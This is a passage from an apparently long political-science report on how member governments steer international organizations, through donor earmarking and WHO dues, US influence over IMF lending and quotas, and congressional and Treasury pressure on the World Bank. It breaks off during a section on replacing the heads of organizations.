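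Secretariats can also refuse money. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes a study of earmarked funding from 37 wealthy donor countries between 1990 and 2020. The study found that far-right governments spent on average 30 percent less on international organizations than other governments did. One reason the researchers give is that UN organizations limit the kinds of projects they will accept. Such governments may also think less of international organizations, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the secretariats' power to refuse.

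Staff can play donors off against each other only if another donor is willing to pay. Ten contributors provided 60 percent of the money for WHO's 2024–2025 base budget. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that dependence on a few governments is a deeper problem than earmarking.

The aid cuts of 2025 supported that argument. Official development aid fell 23 percent, the largest annual fall on record, and Hendra reports that the five biggest donor countries accounted for almost all of it. Agencies that lost American grants therefore found other large donors cutting too. In MOPAN's survey, 16 of 18 organizations were looking for new money or new donors, but few had escaped serious cuts. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, was one that did well. It raised a record $663.6 million in voluntary funding in 2024 and credited strong support from the EU. So having many donors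 may give a secretariat some freedom when aid is growing, but it gives much less when they all cut back at once.

### Attempts to reverse it

In the 2018 Funding Compact, UN member governments promised to give a larger share of their money as core funding, and agencies promised in return to become more transparent and efficient. Graham found in 2024 that the core share of voluntary funding had fallen since 2018. The compact has no public ranking of donors against their promises, and Hendra wants one.

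Each government benefits when others give flexible money, but gets more credit at home for earmarking its own. Heinzel and colleagues cite research finding that voters in donor countries prefer earmarked aid. Some governments have resisted earmarking, including Sweden, which helped start the practice and now has a policy of limiting it.

The cuts moved the UN system further from the compact's goal. Core contributions fell 27 percent in 2025, while Hendra gives a projected 12 percent fall in total contributions to the system's development and humanitarian work. If both figures are right, the core share shrank by about a sixth in one year.

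WHO's members tried a more binding approach in 2022, when they agreed to raise their dues from 16 percent of the budget in 2020–2021 to 50 percent of the core budget by 2030–2031. This would return money to the assembly's control. Members have since approved two increases of 20 percent.

The second increase came in May 2025, after the United States had announced that it would leave. WHO had already written off $261 million in American dues for 2024–2025, along with $259 million in voluntary grants, and had lowered the total dues it expected from $1,148 million to $887 million. If the remaining members pay 20 percent more, their dues will come to about $1,064 million, still less than the original $1,148 million.

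Health Policy Watch, a news outlet, put dues at 40 percent of WHO's new $4.2 billion base budget, but that share looks too high. Even with the American share included, a 20 percent increase on $1,148 million gives $1,378 million, or 33 percent of the budget. The same amount would have been 26 percent of the $5.3 billion that WHO first planned to spend, so cutting the budget moved WHO closer to its target without bringing in any money. CGD reports that dues have fallen to 17 percent, which is probably their share of all revenue, including money for polio and emergencies.

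*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the base budget was still $420 million short by May 2026. WHO was on course to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-year. Its emergency fund, which pays for the first response to an outbreak, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Higher dues give the assembly more control only if members pay them, and members had paid only about 70 percent of their dues, leaving more than $184 million unpaid for 2025 alone.

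Members are scheduled to decide in May 2027 on the next increase in dues. Some large contributors already treat dues and voluntary funding very differently. China is now the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* that Germany plans further cuts to its global health spending while its WHO dues rise slightly. If other donors do the same, WHO's assembly could control half of the core budget mainly because earmarked funding has shrunk.

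## US influence over IMF loans and quota increases

The International Monetary Fund lends mainly from its members' quotas, so a government cannot reserve its contribution for a friendly borrower as a WHO donor can reserve a grant for vaccines. The government can only try to influence which countries the Fund lends to and on what terms. Most research on whether this works is about the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder.

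The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. In return, the borrower accepts conditions, such as a ceiling on government borrowing or the sale of state companies. *Partisan Technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2017) counted an average of 13 conditions per loan between 1983 and 2012. South Korea accepted 3 in 1983, and Ukraine accepted 58 in 1997.

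### How the Fund decides on a loan

IMF staff first negotiate a loan package with the borrowing government. The managing director, the first deputy and a few senior officials then decide whether to put it to the Executive Board, where directors represent the member governments. The largest shareholders have their own directors, while groups of smaller members share one. The Board must approve every loan but seldom takes a formal vote. The managing director chairs the discussion and declares a consensus, taking into account how many votes each speaker holds.

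The Board routinely approves what it receives, so the important decisions come earlier. Park and Stone's *Lobbying for Conditionality* describes the Board as weak and the Fund's top management as largely autonomous in most cases. Staff also know what the directors will accept, and they avoid submitting packages likely to fail.

### Two American levers

American influence comes partly from the voting rules. Each member has the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. The most important decisions, including quota increases, need 85 percent. All the other members together have only 83.51 percent, so none of these decisions can pass without American consent.

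Loans, however, need only a simple majority. In April 1995 the United States had 17.83 percent of the votes, so it could neither pass nor block a loan alone. Even combined with Germany, Japan, France and Britain, it had less than 39 percent. The veto may still help indirectly, because other governments hesitate to oppose a borrower the United States favors when they may need American support later.

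The United States also exerts influence through informal contact. The American director must by law clear decisions with the Treasury secretary, and Treasury officials talk to IMF staff continuously. These officials routinely see confidential information that other directors do not get, and IMF management consults them closely before taking a proposal to the Board.

According to Park and Stone, the United States usually leaves IMF management alone, because the large shareholders mostly agree on what borrowers should do, but it steps in when it has an urgent interest of its own. They report that it determined the size and main conditions of loans to Mexico in 1995, South Korea in 1997 and Argentina in 2000 and 2001, although other leading members were skeptical. In each case, some directors felt they had not been properly consulted and called for changes in how the Fund is run.

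Randall Stone explains US influence over the IMF as a bargain. Other members get more say in ordinary times than their votes would give them, and in exchange they put up with the United States occasionally taking control. The bargain depends on American restraint. After the quarrels over Asia and Argentina, the Obama administration stayed in the background for much of the euro crisis, and Germany took the lead.

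This informal influence does not extend to the Fund's general policies. Members expect those policies to affect them directly, so the Board's directors debate them more seriously, dissent more often and follow the formal voting rules. On these policies, the United States can block a change it dislikes but needs broad support to make one.

### What the loan records show

Case studies had suggested for years that politics affected IMF lending. In one project, at least a third of seventeen borrowers got better terms because major shareholders intervened (cited in Thacker 1999). *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (Thacker 1999) tested the influence of politics statistically, using data on 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994.

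Thacker measured each country's closeness to the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly, using only the ten to fifteen votes a year that the State Department had listed as important. A country scored 1 for each vote with the United States, 0 for each vote against and 0.5 for each abstention or absence, and its average score was its position for the year. He then estimated how that position, and any recent change in it, affected the country's chance of getting a loan, adjusting for its debts, income and balance of payments.

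A country that shifted its votes toward the United States became more likely to get a loan, and switching one vote in ten raised the odds by about a third. Simply being close to the United States had no statistically significant effect over the whole decade. The table gives Thacker's estimates of the chance of a loan in a given year for an otherwise average country.

| Earlier position | Moves to 0 | Moves to 0.25 | Moves to 0.5 | Moves to 0.75 | Moves to 1 |
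|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always against the US) | 6.5% | 12.1% | 21.3% | 34.8% | 51.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% | 29.8% |
| 1 (always with the US) | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

An opponent that moved to the middle had a better chance (21.3 percent) than an ally that stayed perfectly loyal (14.7 percent). The largest moves in the table are unrealistic, though. A more typical shift of about 0.16 would raise the chance for a country in the middle from 9.9 to about 14 percent.

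From 1985 to 1989, only movement toward the United States mattered, but after the Cold War, from 1990 to 1994, steady allies had an advantage too. Thacker concluded that politics might be affecting the Fund more than before. He also found that countries whose earlier loans the Fund had canceled were more likely to get new ones, which would be unexpected if the Fund lent on economic grounds alone. But he cautioned that countries that have borrowed once may be more willing to ask again.

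Countries that democratize or open their markets might change their UN votes and also become better borrowers. Thacker added measures of democracy, trade openness and budget deficits in a smaller sample, and the effect of moving toward the US in UN votes remained. He could not separate American influence from that of the IMF's other rich shareholders, who tend to vote alike at the UN.

Later researchers looked for other signs of influence. Oatley and Yackee found that countries that owed a lot to American banks received larger loans. Stone found that the United States and other large members used loans to pursue foreign policy aims in Africa. Copelovitch argued that American influence shrinks when the large shareholders' financial interests diverge, because the staff then answer to several members that want different things.

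Axel Dreher and colleagues found that countries serving two-year terms on the UN Security Council were more likely than others to have IMF programs. In a sample of up to 314 loans to 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, these countries also received about 30 percent fewer conditions. This is better evidence of political lending than similar voting records, because a temporary seat often depends on regional turn-taking and has little to do with a country's need for money. But these findings do not show whether the United States or the large shareholders as a group arranged the favors, and scholars still disagree on whether anyone explicitly traded loans for votes.

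### What newer work disputes

Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know*, argue that the evidence of American dominance relies too heavily on UN General Assembly votes. The assembly's agenda changes from year to year, so two countries can seem to move apart when neither has changed its views. Some governments also vote with the United States only because they fear losing aid. Across IMF loans from 1981 to 2017, the correlation between a borrower's distance from the United States in those votes and the size of its loan was only −0.07.

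Replacing UN votes with two measures of longer-term ties, the number of treaties two countries share and the number of international organizations they both belong to, made the evidence of American influence "mixed, at best". In some models, countries with weaker ties to the United States were more likely to get a loan. A simple average of closeness to the five largest shareholders often explained the results just as well as closeness to the United States alone did.

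Copelovitch and Powers's criticism weakens the claim that the Fund steadily favors America's friends, but it weakens Thacker's main result less. Treaties and memberships change slowly, so measures based on them would largely miss governments that had just changed sides, the kind Thacker found the Fund rewarded. The low correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it does not adjust for borrowers' economic needs and leaves out countries that never got a loan. Copelovitch and Powers did not re-examine the Security Council findings.

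The United States can rescue a country by itself, for example with a direct loan or an emergency currency line from its central bank. Stone sees this as a source of leverage inside the Fund. Copelovitch and Powers doubt this. They say the other shareholders are often more worried that the United States will turn to the Fund before using its own money.

Copelovitch and Rickard's work on managing directors also suggests that control is shared. Loans carried fewer and milder conditions when the managing director came from the political left, but only when the governments of the five largest shareholders also leaned far enough left. A managing director may be able to act on personal views mainly when the large shareholders share them.

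The evidence that the United States influences IMF lending is therefore stronger for a few large crises, where researchers can trace who decided what, than for ordinary loans.

### Influence is not the same as correcting drift

If the Fund's staff were already following the members' shared rules, an American intervention to get a loan for an ally moved the Fund toward one shareholder's wishes rather than correcting a departure from those rules. Getting such a loan therefore does not mean that the United States has reined in the Fund.

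Other members may see that movement as drift. The Fund's stated policy is to lend on economic grounds and to treat borrowers alike whatever their politics, so a government that supports that policy has reason to object if a borrower gets easier terms for switching sides at the UN. The directors who complained after Mexico, Korea and Argentina were objecting to American control, not to staff who had escaped control. Their position was awkward, though, because the Board had approved all of those loans.

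American pressure can also help the staff do their job. In 2015 European governments wanted the Fund to join a third rescue of Greece without writing off any of the debt Greece owed them. IMF officials doubted that Greece could ever repay its debts. The Fund refused to take part without substantial debt relief, and Park and Stone think it could refuse only because the United States firmly supported it. This was an improvement by the standard of careful lending, although several leading members opposed it.

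US aims at the IMF are not always unified. Park and Stone matched American lobbying records since 1999 with the conditions on IMF loans, and their preliminary results suggest that the American position sometimes reflects what banks want. When financial firms lobbied specifically on banking, later loans carried more of the financial conditions that banks tend to like. Loans carried fewer conditions when the same firms lobbied on many subjects at once, as they do in a major crisis. Lobbying by other kinds of firms had no comparable effect. The results do not yet adjust for which countries enter IMF programs.

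### Why Congress has leverage of its own

The Treasury handles daily business with the Fund, but Congress controls the money. The 1945 law under which the United States joined bars the president or anyone else from agreeing to change the American quota without Congress's authorization. Members review quotas about every five years. Broz and Hawes (2006), in *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund*, list eight large increases up to 1999, and none took effect before Congress consented.

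Other governments therefore have to satisfy the administration and then wait for approval from Congress, which took no part in the negotiations. Ngaire Woods, whom Broz and Hawes quote, argues that this makes the United States more powerful, because IMF officials and other shareholders are used to placating Congress as well as the Treasury. The threat of rejection is believable because some members of Congress would be happy to vote no.

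Broz and Hawes studied four votes in the US House of Representatives solely on IMF funding, three in 1983 and one in 1998. Conservative members were more likely to oppose the funding. Members who got a larger share of their campaign money from big international banks, or whose districts had more college graduates, were more likely to support it. A one-standard-deviation increase in the banks' share raised the chance of support by about 12 percentage points for a Democrat and 6 for a Republican. The same increase in college graduates raised it by up to 14 points for a Democrat and about half as much for a Republican.

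Broz and Hawes explain that IMF rescues protect banks from losses on foreign loans, and that graduates tend to gain from the open world economy the Fund supports. They measured donations from the previous election cycle, so the votes could not have caused the donations. But banks may also have given money to politicians who already agreed with them, so the 12 points probably overstate the effect of donations.

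A congressional vote on IMF money is partly a vote on domestic matters. In 1983, for example, many members of Congress feared that a quota increase would bail out reckless banks. Congress combined the increase with stricter supervision of American banks, and the House passed the bill by 217 votes to 211. The bill changed American law but did not require the Fund itself to change.

### The 1998 increase and the Meltzer commission

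In January 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the IMF's members agreed to raise quotas by 45 percent. The Clinton administration asked Congress for $18 billion, part of it for a new emergency credit line called the New Arrangements to Borrow. The Senate put the money in a spending bill, but the House moved it to a separate bill. On April 23, a Democratic motion to restore the money failed 186 to 222, with Democrats voting 164 to 28 in favor and Republicans 193 to 22 against.

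Congress approved the money about six months later. By then the crisis had spread to Russia and Brazil, and Clinton had called the delay irresponsible. Broz and Hawes attribute the approval partly to opponents' fear that voters would blame them for a global recession. So Congress has limited leverage in an emergency, when refusing the money could also hurt Americans.

As part of the deal, Congress created a commission, chaired by the economist Allan Meltzer, to review the IMF and the World Bank. It reported in March 2000, with eight members in favor and three against. Its main concern about the IMF was moral hazard, the danger that banks and governments take bigger risks because they expect a rescue. The majority wanted the IMF to stop long-term lending to poor countries and focus on short-term loans in crises, mainly to countries that had met certain standards in advance.

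The Treasury opposed the commission's main proposals, and the Fund did not rebuild its lending around them, so the commission did little directly to change the Fund's behavior. One reason is that the quota increase had taken effect in January 1999, fourteen months before the report appeared, so Congress could no longer withhold the money to get the recommendations adopted. In 2009 the Fund did introduce a credit line for countries that qualify in advance, but it was responding to a different crisis.

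### The five-year wait for the 2010 reform

In December 2010 the Fund's members agreed to double quotas and shift more than 6 percent of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. China would become the third-largest shareholder, and European countries would give up two seats on the Board. The United States would keep its veto. Its larger quota would add little to its total financial commitment, because its emergency credit line to the Fund would shrink by a similar amount.

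The Obama administration had helped negotiate the reform but could not get it through Congress. In March 2014 Senate leaders removed it from an aid bill for Ukraine after House Republicans objected. The Fund's members had agreed on the reform, but they had to wait five years for Congress, which approved it in December 2015 as part of a large spending law. The reform took effect in January 2016.

Congress also used the approval to seek a change in lending policy. Before 2010, the Fund could make a very large loan only if the borrower's debt was likely to be sustainable. To lend to Greece, the Board created an exemption for cases where a crisis might spread to other countries. In the 2015 law, Congress pressed for an end to this exemption, and the Board abolished it the following month.

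This is the clearest case of congressional pressure leading to a change in the Fund's rules. But Congress was not the only cause, because IMF staff had been proposing to drop the exemption since 2014. The pressure probably helped the Board complete a change that many at the Fund already wanted. Meanwhile, the emerging economies, which had no part in the dispute over Greece, had waited years for the votes they had been promised.

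### The review now waiting for Congress

The current quota increase still needs members' consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records that on December 15, 2023, the members proposed raising all quotas by 50 percent and reducing the emergency credit lines. Members originally had until November 15, 2024, to consent. The IMF moved the deadline to May 2025, then in later extensions to May 2026, and on May 8, 2026, it extended the deadline by another six months.

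The US quota is still about 83.0 billion SDRs, according to the IMF, and would rise by about 41.5 billion under the quota review. The president's budget request for 2026 asked Congress to approve the review, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said she was optimistic that Congress would approve it that year. But *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) shows that in mid-October the Treasury was still working to get approval.

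The delay has hurt the Fund less than one might expect from the figures. Georgieva said the Fund already had a "big cushion" of resources, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also wants a narrower agenda for the Fund, called them sufficient. The increase would mainly replace borrowed money with permanent capital. Since every quota would rise by the same percentage, it would not shift voting power toward China or other fast-growing economies.

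That argument has moved to the next review. Bessent wants any redistribution of shares to follow a new formula and reflect members' relative positions in the world economy. The *China Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*, in an April 2026 House committee text, would require the Treasury to report to a House committee at least seven days before the Fund considers any proposal to give China more votes. The United States can already veto such a proposal, so the requirement would mainly give Congress a chance to object before the Treasury agrees to it.

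## Shareholder pressure on what the World Bank and IMF work on

To change what an institution works on, rather than the terms one borrower gets, shareholders have to change the rules that staff apply to every project or the money available for a whole subject. The United States has led two campaigns of this kind. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Congress and environmental groups pressed the World Bank to stop financing projects that destroyed forests and drove people off their land. Since April 2025, the US Treasury has pressed both the Bank and the IMF to do less on climate change and social issues.

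The World Bank lends to governments for development projects such as roads, power plants and schools. Its executive board has weighted votes, like the IMF's, and the United States is the largest shareholder but cannot block an ordinary loan alone. The United States has more leverage over the Bank's funding. Donors replenish the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, about every three years, and Congress has to approve the American share each time.

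### The Pelosi amendment

In the 1980s the World Bank helped pay for a highway through Rondônia, a Brazilian state in the Amazon. Settlers followed the road, cleared large areas of forest and brought diseases deadly to indigenous people, according to Brigham Young University's *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*. The U.S. Congress began holding hearings on such projects in 1983. The Bank responded by reorganizing and set up a central environment division in 1987. But two years later it still had no systematic way to assess a project's environmental effects, according to *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies* (Sanford and Fletcher, 1998), a study by Congress's research service.

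Congress could not give orders to the World Bank or the regional development banks, so it restricted how the American director at each bank could vote. It did this in 1989 through the Pelosi amendment, named after its sponsor, Representative Nancy Pelosi. Since 1991, these directors may not vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless they and the public have had an environmental assessment for at least 120 days.

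Between 1992 and 1996, American directors opposed loans on these grounds more than 100 times, and the boards approved virtually all of the loans. But all the major banks adopted environmental assessments and most began publishing them, so the United States had far fewer loans to oppose after 1993. American officials also raised objections while staff were still preparing projects, and staff changed some of the projects before the vote. Sanford and Fletcher report that most observers gave the amendment much of the credit for these changes.

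The votes probably mattered mainly as a warning. Staff knew which projects the largest donor would oppose, and they knew that Congress, which received a quarterly memorandum on these votes, would decide on the next replenishment.

The banks sorted projects by environmental risk. Category A projects needed a full assessment, while category B projects needed only as much analysis as seemed appropriate. Some project managers tried to get their projects into category B, often successfully, and in most cases only about 10 percent of a bank's projects ended up in category A. The World Bank's own evaluations found that assessments often came too late to affect a project's design, or that the designers did not use them. The Bank could therefore satisfy the amendment without changing its projects much.

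Enforcement depended on the Treasury, which sometimes read the amendment more narrowly than Congress did. The Treasury argued that the amendment did not cover the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's arm for lending to private companies. Congress settled the matter in a spending law for 1998. In the press release *Bush Administration Stifles Environmental Reviews of International Projects US Aid*, the campaign group PEER later accused Treasury officials of blocking reviews that the amendment required.

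### Narmada and the Morse review

The dispute over the Sardar Sarovar dam, on the Narmada River in western India, did the most to bring other shareholders over to the American side. In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the dam and its canals. The reservoir would displace at least 100,000 people, and protesters in India won support from groups in Europe, Japan and North America. In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, took the unusual step of commissioning an outside review. Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led it, with the Canadian lawyer Thomas Berger as his deputy.

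Their June 1992 report found that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project. Because the findings were based on the Bank's own written rules, other governments could not easily dismiss them as an American complaint.

Even so, the board did not stop the loan. In October 1992, directors with about 42 percent of the votes, including those for the United States, Germany and Japan, opposed continuing, but the majority gave India six months to meet a set of targets. In March 1993, just before the deadline, India gave up the remaining $170 million and went on building without the Bank. This ended the Bank's part in the project and its leverage over how Indian officials treated the displaced families.

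Another review in 1992, by Bank vice president Willi Wappenhans, suggested that the problem went well beyond one dam. The Bank itself rated more than a third of the projects it completed in 1991 as unsatisfactory, and its staff had stronger incentives to get loans approved than to make them work. Bridgeman argued in *World Bank Reform in the "Post-Policy" Era* (2001) that this "culture of approval" still undermined compliance with the Bank's environmental and social rules.

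### The replenishment and the Inspection Panel

In December 1992, donors agreed to put about $18 billion into IDA over three years. The United States promised $3.75 billion, about 21 percent. Environmental groups urged Congress to withhold the money. Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee that had to authorize it, wanted the Bank to open its documents to the public and create an independent body to hear complaints. Directors from Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Malaysia had also proposed an inspection unit early in 1993, so the idea had support from borrowers as well as donors.

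The World Bank's board approved a new disclosure policy in August 1993 and created the Inspection Panel in September. Congress then authorized two years of the three-year US contribution, so that it could see how the Bank carried out the reforms before releasing the rest. Congress gave up this kind of leverage in 1998, when it approved the IMF quota increase before the Meltzer commission had reported.

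The Panel opened in 1994. It has three members, who can never work for the Bank afterwards. Two or more people who believe the Bank broke its own policies and harmed them can file a complaint. Management responds, and the Panel recommends to the board whether to investigate. If the board approves an investigation, the Panel reports on whether staff followed the policies, management proposes remedies, and the board decides what to do. The Panel cannot stop a loan or order compensation.

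Political scientists compare this kind of oversight to a fire alarm, because the governing body acts on complaints from the people affected rather than inspecting every project itself. The complainants supply the information, which helps with the problem in the eleven-member example, where no small member would pay for an audit that benefited everyone. But this oversight catches only the violations that somebody notices and dares to report.

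The first complaint concerned Arun III, a planned dam in Nepal. The Panel found violations, and in 1995 a new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew the Bank from the project. Borrowing governments on the board then resisted several other investigations. In 1999 the directors agreed to authorize investigations without first debating the merits of each complaint.

### Did the Bank's lending change?

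In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney examined the Bank's loans as well as its new rules. They sorted loans from 1980 to 2000 into five types: traditional (mostly infrastructure), agriculture, finance, social and environmental. In 1980 traditional loans made up almost half of the portfolio. By 1998 social and environmental projects were the most common types, and environmental projects later reached 17 percent of the total. The mix changed significantly after 1985 and 1992, when leaders in Congress threatened to withdraw funding.

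Nielson and Tierney explain the change by treating the member states as a "collective principal", a group that controls the Bank jointly. Once enough members agreed, they could change the Bank's hiring, monitoring and approval procedures. Nielson compared this slow process to turning an ocean liner.

Tamar Gutner objected in a 2005 comment that practice had lagged behind the rules. She accepted that principal-agent theory was a promising way to study international organizations, but criticized Nielson and Tierney's methods and data. In her article on conflicting mandates from the same year, she also treated the Bank's performance as still uneven after many reforms. Nielson and Tierney replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005), clarifying their claims and proposing ways to answer the research questions she had raised.

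The two sides were largely measuring different things. Nielson and Tierney measured which kinds of projects the Bank financed, while Gutner was interested in how well its work met its environmental mandate. A bank can improve on one measure and not the other. If 17 of every 100 loans are environmental and average $50 million, while the other 83 average $100 million, environmental loans make up 17 percent of projects but only about 9 percent of the money. If a $100 million highway project spends $5 million on routing the road around a forest, it still counts as a traditional loan, although the new route may protect more forest than several environmental projects would.

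Tierney himself later helped develop a better measure. *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?* (Powers, Roberts and Tierney, 2009) argues that the budgets of individual projects show environmental spending more accurately than project descriptions or portfolio totals. A measure based on budgets would include the $5 million spent on the highway's route. The paper's argument supports at least part of Gutner's criticism of the data.

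Other evidence suggests that practice lagged. According to Foreign Policy in Focus' *World Bank’s Environmental Reform Agenda*, the Bank hired environmental specialists, but economists still overwhelmingly dominated its professional staff. Environmental Defense Fund's *Internal Review says World Bank Must Reform its Approach to the Environment* (2008) reports that the Bank's own evaluators, in a review of 1990–2007, found that the Bank still integrated environmental goals poorly into its work. The group had campaigned against the Bank for years, so it probably chose the harshest findings, but the evaluators had no similar motive to be harsh.

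The timing does not prove that Congress caused the shift in lending. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro also increased demand for environmental projects. Social lending grew as well, though the environmental campaign had not asked for it, so part of the change probably came from new ideas about development. The evidence of shareholder influence is stronger for the Inspection Panel, because Congress set a condition and the board met it within months.

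### The Treasury's campaign against "mission creep"

In a speech in Washington on April 23, 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the IMF and the World Bank had enduring value and that the administration would gladly cooperate with them if they kept to their missions (Reuters, 2025). He complained that the IMF devoted "disproportionate time and resources" to climate change, gender and social issues (Axios, *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank*, 2025). He also wanted the World Bank to put more money into fossil fuels, according to Schonhardt's *Bessent accuses World Bank and IMF of climate ‘mission creep’* (2025).

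The speech relieved many officials who had feared worse. The United States was already leaving WHO, and Project 2025, a plan by conservative policy groups, had proposed leaving the Bank and the Fund too. The Center for Global Development took the speech as a sign that Treasury experts would guide policy toward both institutions, and elsewhere described many of the demands as "standard Treasury fare".

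The administration also showed it was willing to cut funding. It asked Congress for $3.2 billion for IDA, a fifth less than the $4 billion the Biden administration had pledged, and decided not to honor an American pledge to the African Development Fund. But it did not say publicly how much funding depended on each reform, so neither institution could be sure which concessions would protect its money.

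Bessent reviewed the results in a statement on October 14, 2026. The table draws mainly on *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*.

| Subject | What the Treasury wants | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank climate work | Less of it | The Bank has dropped its climate finance target | Staff can still approve climate projects |
| World Bank energy lending | An end to the ban on financing upstream oil and gas | IDA has approved a project on West African gas supply | The formal ban |
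| World Bank lending to better-off countries | No more loans to governments that have long met the criteria for graduating from Bank support | The Bank plans to phase out lending to China and Poland | Lending to other such countries |
| IMF economic analysis | More on imbalances between countries and the policies behind them | Policy reviews give more weight to trade and payments | Too little, in the Treasury's view, on exchange rates and state support for industry |
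| IMF climate lending | Less of it | No cut that Bessent mentioned | The Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which lends for long-term problems such as climate change |
| Cost of both executive boards | A freeze or cut in budgets and salaries | No cut that Bessent mentioned | Spending of over $200 million a year |

Bessent has reason to claim results while asking for more, so his statement is not a neutral record. He attributes the Bank's jobs initiative to its return to basics, but the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had already made jobs a priority in 2024. The end of the Bank's climate target, announced in June 2026, is a clearer change. *What happened at the most important gathering of global finance chiefs?* (McNair, 2026) notes that activists criticized the Bank for ending its goal of putting 45 percent of its financing into projects with climate benefits.

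The Bank's energy policy has changed only partly. In June 2025 its board agreed to end its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear power, and the United States is now contributing to a trust fund for nuclear energy. But the directors could not agree on upstream gas (exploration and extraction). The Bank had said in 2017 that it would stop financing upstream oil and gas after 2019, except for some gas projects in the poorest countries. Since IDA lends only to poor countries, the West African project does not show that the ban is no longer in effect.

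### The G20 guest list

On December 2, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the United States was not inviting the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, or the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, to the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter, according to The News International's *United States’ G20 summit sees an unexpected twist over IMF attendance* (2026). Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) credits Bloomberg for the first report and also cites its own sources, who were briefed on the decision. An IMF spokesperson said Georgieva would not attend, and the Bank said it had not yet received an invitation. Georgieva had attended every summit since taking office in 2019, and Banga every one since 2023.

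There is little evidence that the United States left the heads of the IMF and World Bank out of the G20 summit as punishment, although the decision came seven weeks after Bessent warned that the Fund might "risk being sidelined". The United States wanted a smaller summit and also left out the heads of the UN and other organizations (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*). Neither institution loses money or votes by missing the summit. Britain, which will lead the G20 in 2027, has privately indicated that it plans to invite both heads.

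### Why one campaign moved faster

Ten years passed between the first congressional hearings on the Bank's environmental record and the creation of the Inspection Panel, but the Bank dropped its climate target fourteen months after Bessent's speech.

The main reason is probably that the Treasury asked for something easier. The Bank can drop a target with one decision, but to assess projects it had to hire specialists, write procedures and persuade managers to use them. A target is also easier to restore, since a future American administration could ask for the climate goal back. The Inspection Panel, by contrast, has outlasted several changes of government in Washington and still hears complaints.

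The environmental campaign also had a broader coalition, which included members of Congress, campaign groups in several countries and directors from both donor and borrowing states. The Treasury has found enough support for some changes, such as financing nuclear power, but the members have not jointly endorsed its wider program. The Development Committee, in which ministers from 25 countries or groups of countries steer both institutions on development, has not agreed on a joint statement since 2022 because its members disagree on how to describe Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That leaves a determined shareholder more room to bargain directly with management.

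It is too early to say how far the Treasury has changed what staff do. So far it can point mainly to targets, strategies and plans. The next few years of lending will be better evidence, but those figures could also mislead. If staff keep financing flood defenses but stop labeling them as climate projects, the recorded share of climate lending will fall even though the loans haven't changed. In the 1990s, the Bank had the opposite incentive, which was to label as many projects as possible as environmental.

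### Mission creep or members' instructions

Members that value the climate work can reply to the charge of "mission creep" that governments asked for the work and staff did not take it on by themselves. The World Bank's governors endorsed a new mission in 2023, ending poverty "on a livable planet", after the Biden administration had pushed for the Bank to do more on climate change. The IMF's board created the Resilience and Sustainability Trust in 2022, and richer members lend it money voluntarily. On this account, the staff had been following instructions, and what changed was the government of the largest shareholder. The commentator gchelwa went further, arguing in *Making sense of Scott Bessent's critique of the IMF and World Bank* that the Treasury wanted both institutions to focus on advancing American interests.

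The Treasury's case is stronger on external imbalances. Members founded the IMF partly to discourage countries from gaining an advantage through their exchange rates, and staff may be reluctant to criticize a large member for doing so. If staff have held back, they have drifted from the Fund's original mandate, and any country that has lost trade as a result could share the American complaint.

The dispute over upstream gas is different because the directors have discussed it and disagreed. If management quietly relaxed the ban to satisfy the United States, the other members would lose control of a policy their directors had not agreed to change.

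## Removing or refusing to reappoint the head

Governments that do not want to spend ten years changing a staff's procedures can try to replace the organization's head, either by refusing them another term or by dismissing them before the current one ends. The United States tried to replace the UN secretary-general in 1996, the head of the chemical weapons organization in 2002 and the UN human rights chief in 2026, and succeeded the first two times.

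### Terms, nominations and votes

Executive heads usually serve a fixed term of four or five years, often renewable. Member states nominate candidates for UN secretary-general, and the candidates publish vision statements and take questions in webcast meetings, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Security Council then recommends one candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. Security Council Report's *Selecting the UN Secretary-General* lists only two new secretaries-general whose selection was not decided by vetoes.

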